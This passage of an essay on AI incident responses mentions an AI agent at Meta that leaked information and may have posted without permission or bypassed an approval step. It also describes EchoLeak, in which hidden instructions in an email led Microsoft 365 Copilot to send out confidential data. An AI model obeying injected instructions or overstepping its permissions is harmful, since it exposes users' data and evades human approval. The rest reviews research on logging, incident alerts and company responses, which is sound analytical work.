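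The paper applies this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send out confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public accounts don't show whether Copilot failed to detect that the instructions were malicious or detected it and followed them anyway. Better detection would help in the first case, but in the second Copilot would need to follow its existing safeguards more reliably. Logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning might show which happened, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

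Similar records would help with the Meta agent's leak. They could show what the agent had read before giving its advice, and whether it had permission to post or bypassed an approval step. Without them, Meta could correct the advice but leave the faulty permission in place.

Privacy makes this kind of record-keeping difficult, because the logs can contain the information people want to protect. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. These limits protect users, but a victim who discovers a leak after six months may find the evidence gone. The paper recommends longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that handle people's money. That seems better than keeping everything, provided few people can read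 the logs.

Companies could also warn each other about failures. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), and Google and Meta did not sign. An alert could help another company fix the same problem if it named the faulty tool or permission, but a category alone would mostly help the company decide where to start looking.

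### Who gets held to account

Because the new reporting duties have produced little public evidence so far, researchers have mostly studied responses through press reports. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AIID. They paid particular attention to 48 incidents with at least one report that the editors had tagged as a response.

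The tag was meant for public statements by the developer or deployer, but only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were official statements. None of the five contained enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. Most of the rest described the reactions of victims, lawmakers and others, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist.

The researchers found that incidents were no more likely to get a response when there was a known company to blame. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. That works out to a response in about 15% of incidents with no known developer or deployer, compared with about 4% of those where one organisation was both.

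The figures suggest that people demand new rules when they have nobody to hold responsible. They don't show that anonymity makes anyone more accountable. Most of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, and the tagged responses came from other people because the culprits were unknown. The editors also began tagging responses only in 2023, which probably favours deepfakes over older incidents.

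In one such case, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates in 2023. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and a student and her mother lobbied lawmakers. New Jersey committed to drafting a law, and members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The AIID preserved a useful record of this response, but nothing in its account suggests that the database or its categories helped bring it about.

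Existing law seems to matter more. The researchers looked at seven incidents that drew a response and in which the company that harmed users had both developed and deployed the system. In three, authorities held the company to account, partly under existing laws on trade and data. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or a temporary change to a feature. Seven cases can't establish a general rule, and harms that break the law may also be more serious. Still, this is some evidence that a category has more effect when an authority can enforce it.

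### Apologies, repairs and denials

Xiao and colleagues studied a wider range of responses. They read the AIAAIC repository's 1,060 complete entries from before December 2024 and found 671 in which someone had done more than talk. They built a taxonomy of responses from 200 of these, then had GPT-4 Turbo apply it to the full collection. (The model was fairly accurate when the researchers checked a sample.)

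| Response | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 (51%) |
| Investigation | 357 (34%) |
| Legal complaint | 176 (17%) |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 (11%) |
| Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 114 (11%) |
| Change to the AI system's design | 112 (11%) |
| Public outcry | 95 (9%) |
| New law or policy | 79 (7%) |
| Compensation | 65 (6%) |
| Permanent end to a product or feature | 47 (4%) |

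AI companies made statements in 489 incidents but paid compensation in only 53. Regulators and other government bodies imposed penalties in 101, including the US Federal Trade Commission's five-year ban on facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Hadan and colleagues' figure of 21% for legal action or penalties covers a broader range of consequences.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that most responses are symbolic and few repair the harm. Statements are so much more common than compensation that the data support this conclusion, even though private settlements are missing. But the press also reports many controversies in which nobody suffered a loss that money could repair, so the 6% figure for compensation is not the share of deserving victims who received it.

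The taxonomy also affects the results. It groups responses under four goals: acknowledgement (54% of incidents), attribution of responsibility (47%), remedy (15%) and reform (28%). It counts public statements as acknowledgement even if the company denies everything. When Tesla was sued over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. This is a response, but it doesn't acknowledge any wrongdoing by Tesla.

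The paper is also inconsistent about removals and recalls, such as deleting an image or recalling a car. Its text discusses them as a remedy, but the percentages only add up if the researchers counted them as reform. Counting them as remedy would raise remedy to as much as 26% of incidents and cut reform to between 17% and 22%. The claim that reform is more common than remedy therefore depends on how removals and recalls are classified.

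In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) give denial its own category. They began with an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risks, which other researchers had drafted from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. They then collected 9,705 news articles from AIM, the AIID and the AIAAIC repository. Using GPT-5-mini, they found descriptions of responses in 6,893 of the articles and, with its help, grouped the responses into categories.

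MIT's taxonomy had 23 subcategories, such as testing, monitoring and data governance. The researchers added nine, most of them in four new categories:

- correction and restriction, such as switching off a feature
- legal and regulatory action
- financial and market measures, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial

The model assigned 23,994 labels, and 9,629 of them (40%) belonged to the new subcategories. The paper describes this as a 67% expansion, which is the number of labels in the new subcategories divided by the number in the old ones. The number of subcategories grew by 39%.

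This is good evidence that a taxonomy drafted from published advice can miss much of what happens in practice. Frameworks recommend what companies should do, so it isn't surprising that none of MIT's categories covered denying responsibility. The exact share is less certain, because the researchers reviewed 300 of the classified texts but report no accuracy figure, and because several articles can describe the same response.

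The study doesn't answer the question in its title, because it records what people did without checking whether it worked. From an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, for example, the model extracted nine statements about YouTube's response, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and stricter enforcement. But according to the article's headline, the app was "STILL showing disturbing videos".

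### Whether classification changed any response

None of these three studies shows that an incident taxonomy led to a faster apology, a better repair or fairer compensation. In each, the researchers classified responses after they had happened. Their categories show that companies make statements far more often than they pay compensation. That finding could help campaigners and lawmakers decide what to demand, but the studies don't follow anyone who tried to use it that way.

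The case for legal categories is stronger, because a company that ignores them can face penalties. They may already be having some effect. OpenAI has filed at least one report, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The EU has also banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images, effective December 2026. The ban lets authorities act against the makers of such software as well as the people who misuse it. It is too early to know whether these first steps are getting help to victims sooner. It is also unclear whether incident taxonomies influenced the ban or lawmakers were responding to the cases themselves.

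Under the EU's delayed timetable, the rules will cover uses such as hiring and credit from December 2027, and AI in regulated products eight months later. Researchers could use this gap to compare how quickly providers in the two groups correct similar faults before and after the first date. They would need the dates on which each provider learned of a fault, fixed it and compensated anyone harmed, rather than counts of reports. The Commission's template records when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but it doesn't define the end date, which could mean the day the provider repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. Those days could be months apart for someone who lost a job because of a biased ranking.
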